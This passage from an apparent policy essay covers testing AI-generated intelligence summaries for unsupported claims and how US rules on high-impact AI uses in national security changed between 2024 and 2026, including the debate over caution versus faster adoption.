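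A result that meets these criteria might read: "We took one claim at random from each of 500 summaries. In 15 cases (3%), the cited report did not support the claim. The 95% confidence interval is 1.8–4.9%." Any manager can interpret this, and another team can replicate it if the testers keep the summaries, the model's version and their written definition of "support". Taking one claim from each summary prevents a few very bad summaries from distorting the result.

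The confidence interval matters when the agency compares versions. Suppose an updated model makes 25 unsupported claims in the same test, or 5%. It looks worse, but two equally good versions would still differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The agency should test more summaries before it blames the update. If it had loosened its definition of "support" between the two tests, it could not compare the results.

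The testers should count each type of error separately and agree in advance how to respond to each count. If ten of the 15 errors were real claims credited to the wrong report, the engineers would have a reason to work on the citation checker. IARPA also wanted targets that allow comparison with the best existing method or another justified baseline. For summaries, a natural baseline is the error rate in summaries written by analysts.

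Tests of this size provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a tool produces no dangerous errors in 300 trials, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 trials without an error. This is another reason to base the rule for such uses on severity.

### How the United States sorted uses in 2024

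The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued on 24 October 2024, listed prohibited uses and "high-impact" uses that required safeguards. A separate category covered decisions about federal staff, such as hiring. The safeguards were optional for all other uses, although the White House encouraged agencies to apply them.

Intelligence analysis appeared on both main lists. Agencies could not distribute analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise that it was. Analysis with such a warning was allowed but counted as high-impact. The CIA disclosed its first AI-generated report in April 2026. If the report was produced fully autonomously, as some accounts say, it belonged in the high-impact category at the time.

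The word "solely" left a gap, since an analyst who changed one sentence of a model's draft could argue that the report no longer rested solely on AI. Under a broader definition, which partly closed this gap, a use also counted as high-impact if the output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. A false report that nearly started an operation would fit that definition, no matter how much a person had edited it.

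Before a high-impact use, an agency had to do several things:

- It compared the expected benefits with the risks and with other ways of doing the task. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, it was not to use the system.
- It tested the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, had people outside the development team evaluate it.
- It trained operators in the system's limits and likely failures, and took steps against automation bias.
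- It made particular people accountable for decisions, and kept monitoring the system once it was in use.

Unlike many of the technical catalogues, these duties cover human errors as well as the model's. But agencies could grant waivers. Under Directive 505, ODNI required intelligence agencies to report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days and to keep an inventory of restricted uses.

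### Whether those rules still apply

The 2024 framework is almost certainly no longer in force. It implemented part of President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds and replaces that memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but ODNI had described the framework as a companion to the Biden memorandum.

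The intelligence community's page *SI Ethics* still causes some confusion by listing a "Framework to Advance SI Governance and Risk Management in National Security". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" under an order of 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new wording suggests that somebody updated the page after the framework lost its legal basis, but it does not show that the framework has regained that basis.

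The June memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same date. It is unclear whether officials issued the policy. It is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules also single out high-impact uses, so the new policy may still sort uses in a similar way.

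The position of Directive 505 is also uncertain. ODNI based the directive's required risk framework on the 2024 restrictions, so part of the directive now refers to rescinded rules. But under the June memorandum, agencies must update their policies once the new guidance appears, which implies that existing policies continue until then. Agencies would be wise to keep following the directive's rules on labelling and human accountability, which do not depend on the 2024 lists.

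If an agency uses a free public chatbot lawfully, on the same terms as everyone else and without modifying it, Directive 505 exempts that use from all its requirements except the risk framework. The labelling rule therefore does not apply. Because the risk framework took its restrictions from the 2024 lists, the rules are least clear for these chatbots, which agencies control less than their other tools. An agency can close the labelling gap by requiring the same label whatever tool the analyst used.

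The rules for British and Australian analysts are harder to establish from public documents. Australia's September 2024 policy on AI in government exempted the intelligence community, though its agencies could adopt parts of the policy voluntarily. In Britain, Hughes and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for AI used in analysis, but the government promised only to consider it. An American analyst who receives an allied report should therefore ask how the ally used AI, since the report may lack a label only because no rule required one.

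### The dispute over caution

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports that some managers of analysis had responded to the uncertainty by banning generative AI, severely limiting it, or confining it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. The US-based Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wrote the report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), drawing on workshops held in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024.

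They had three reasons: the models of the time had technical flaws, the law and policy on using them were unclear, and managers doubted that a model could add much to a trained expert's work. SCSP and ASPI accepted that the worries about technical flaws and unclear rules were "well-founded at present" but thought the agencies were moving too slowly. They expected models to improve far beyond their 2024 level within three years, and adversaries to use them. They also pointed out that analysts who collect and weigh evidence by hand can miss an important report.

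The forecast about capability has proved right, so a ban based on tests of 2024 models needs new tests to justify it. The complaint about unclear rules is relevant again because the main American framework is gone and the status of its replacement is uncertain.

SCSP and ASPI's advice on review is harder to accept. They suggested that AI could make reviewing draft reports more efficient, because several people often check the same text. Some of that checking may be wasteful, but several layers of review are useful if each reviewer catches different errors. An agency should measure whether they do before it removes a layer.

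By 2026, the leaders of American intelligence and defence were arguing for faster adoption of AI. In March, the intelligence director's office was drafting a framework to help agencies do this, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). At a technology conference in Washington that summer, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist" and that the agency had to be "aggressive", as DiMolfetta reports. Bondi (2026), in *L’intelligence deve accettare il rischio tecnologico, dice il capo della Cia*, places the speech in the context of competition with China and Russia.

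Ratcliffe is right that every approach carries some risk, including a ban, which can leave reports unread and lead staff to use chatbots in secret. That is a reason not to demand perfection, but it does not settle how much risk to accept in a particular task. His promise to "course correct" works well for a translation tool, whose mistakes an agency can find and fix, but badly for a strike, which cannot be undone.

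In the June memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and argued that competitors were using military AI with little regard for oversight. It gave no evidence for either claim. It also ordered agencies to test their systems and gave officials 120 days to draw up standard testing methods.

EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change but doubts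 whether people will trust this administration to carry out the safeguards. The memorandum refers to "accountability" but does not list restricted uses. That omission matters more than the tone, because it leaves each agency to decide what needs a check.

In 2026, the Pentagon also adopted a strategy of using AI sooner. One example is a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classification and sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the Pentagon's memo, outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information cause "dysfunction" and endanger the department's mission. That is a serious reason to change them, since excessive secrecy can delay a warning.

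If a model classifies a harmless document as secret, an officer can correct the mistake later, although the delay may do damage. But if it releases a document that identifies a source, nobody can take the information back. The Pentagon could therefore let the model raise a document's classification by itself but require a person to approve every reduction, as long as testers also count the documents it classifies too highly.
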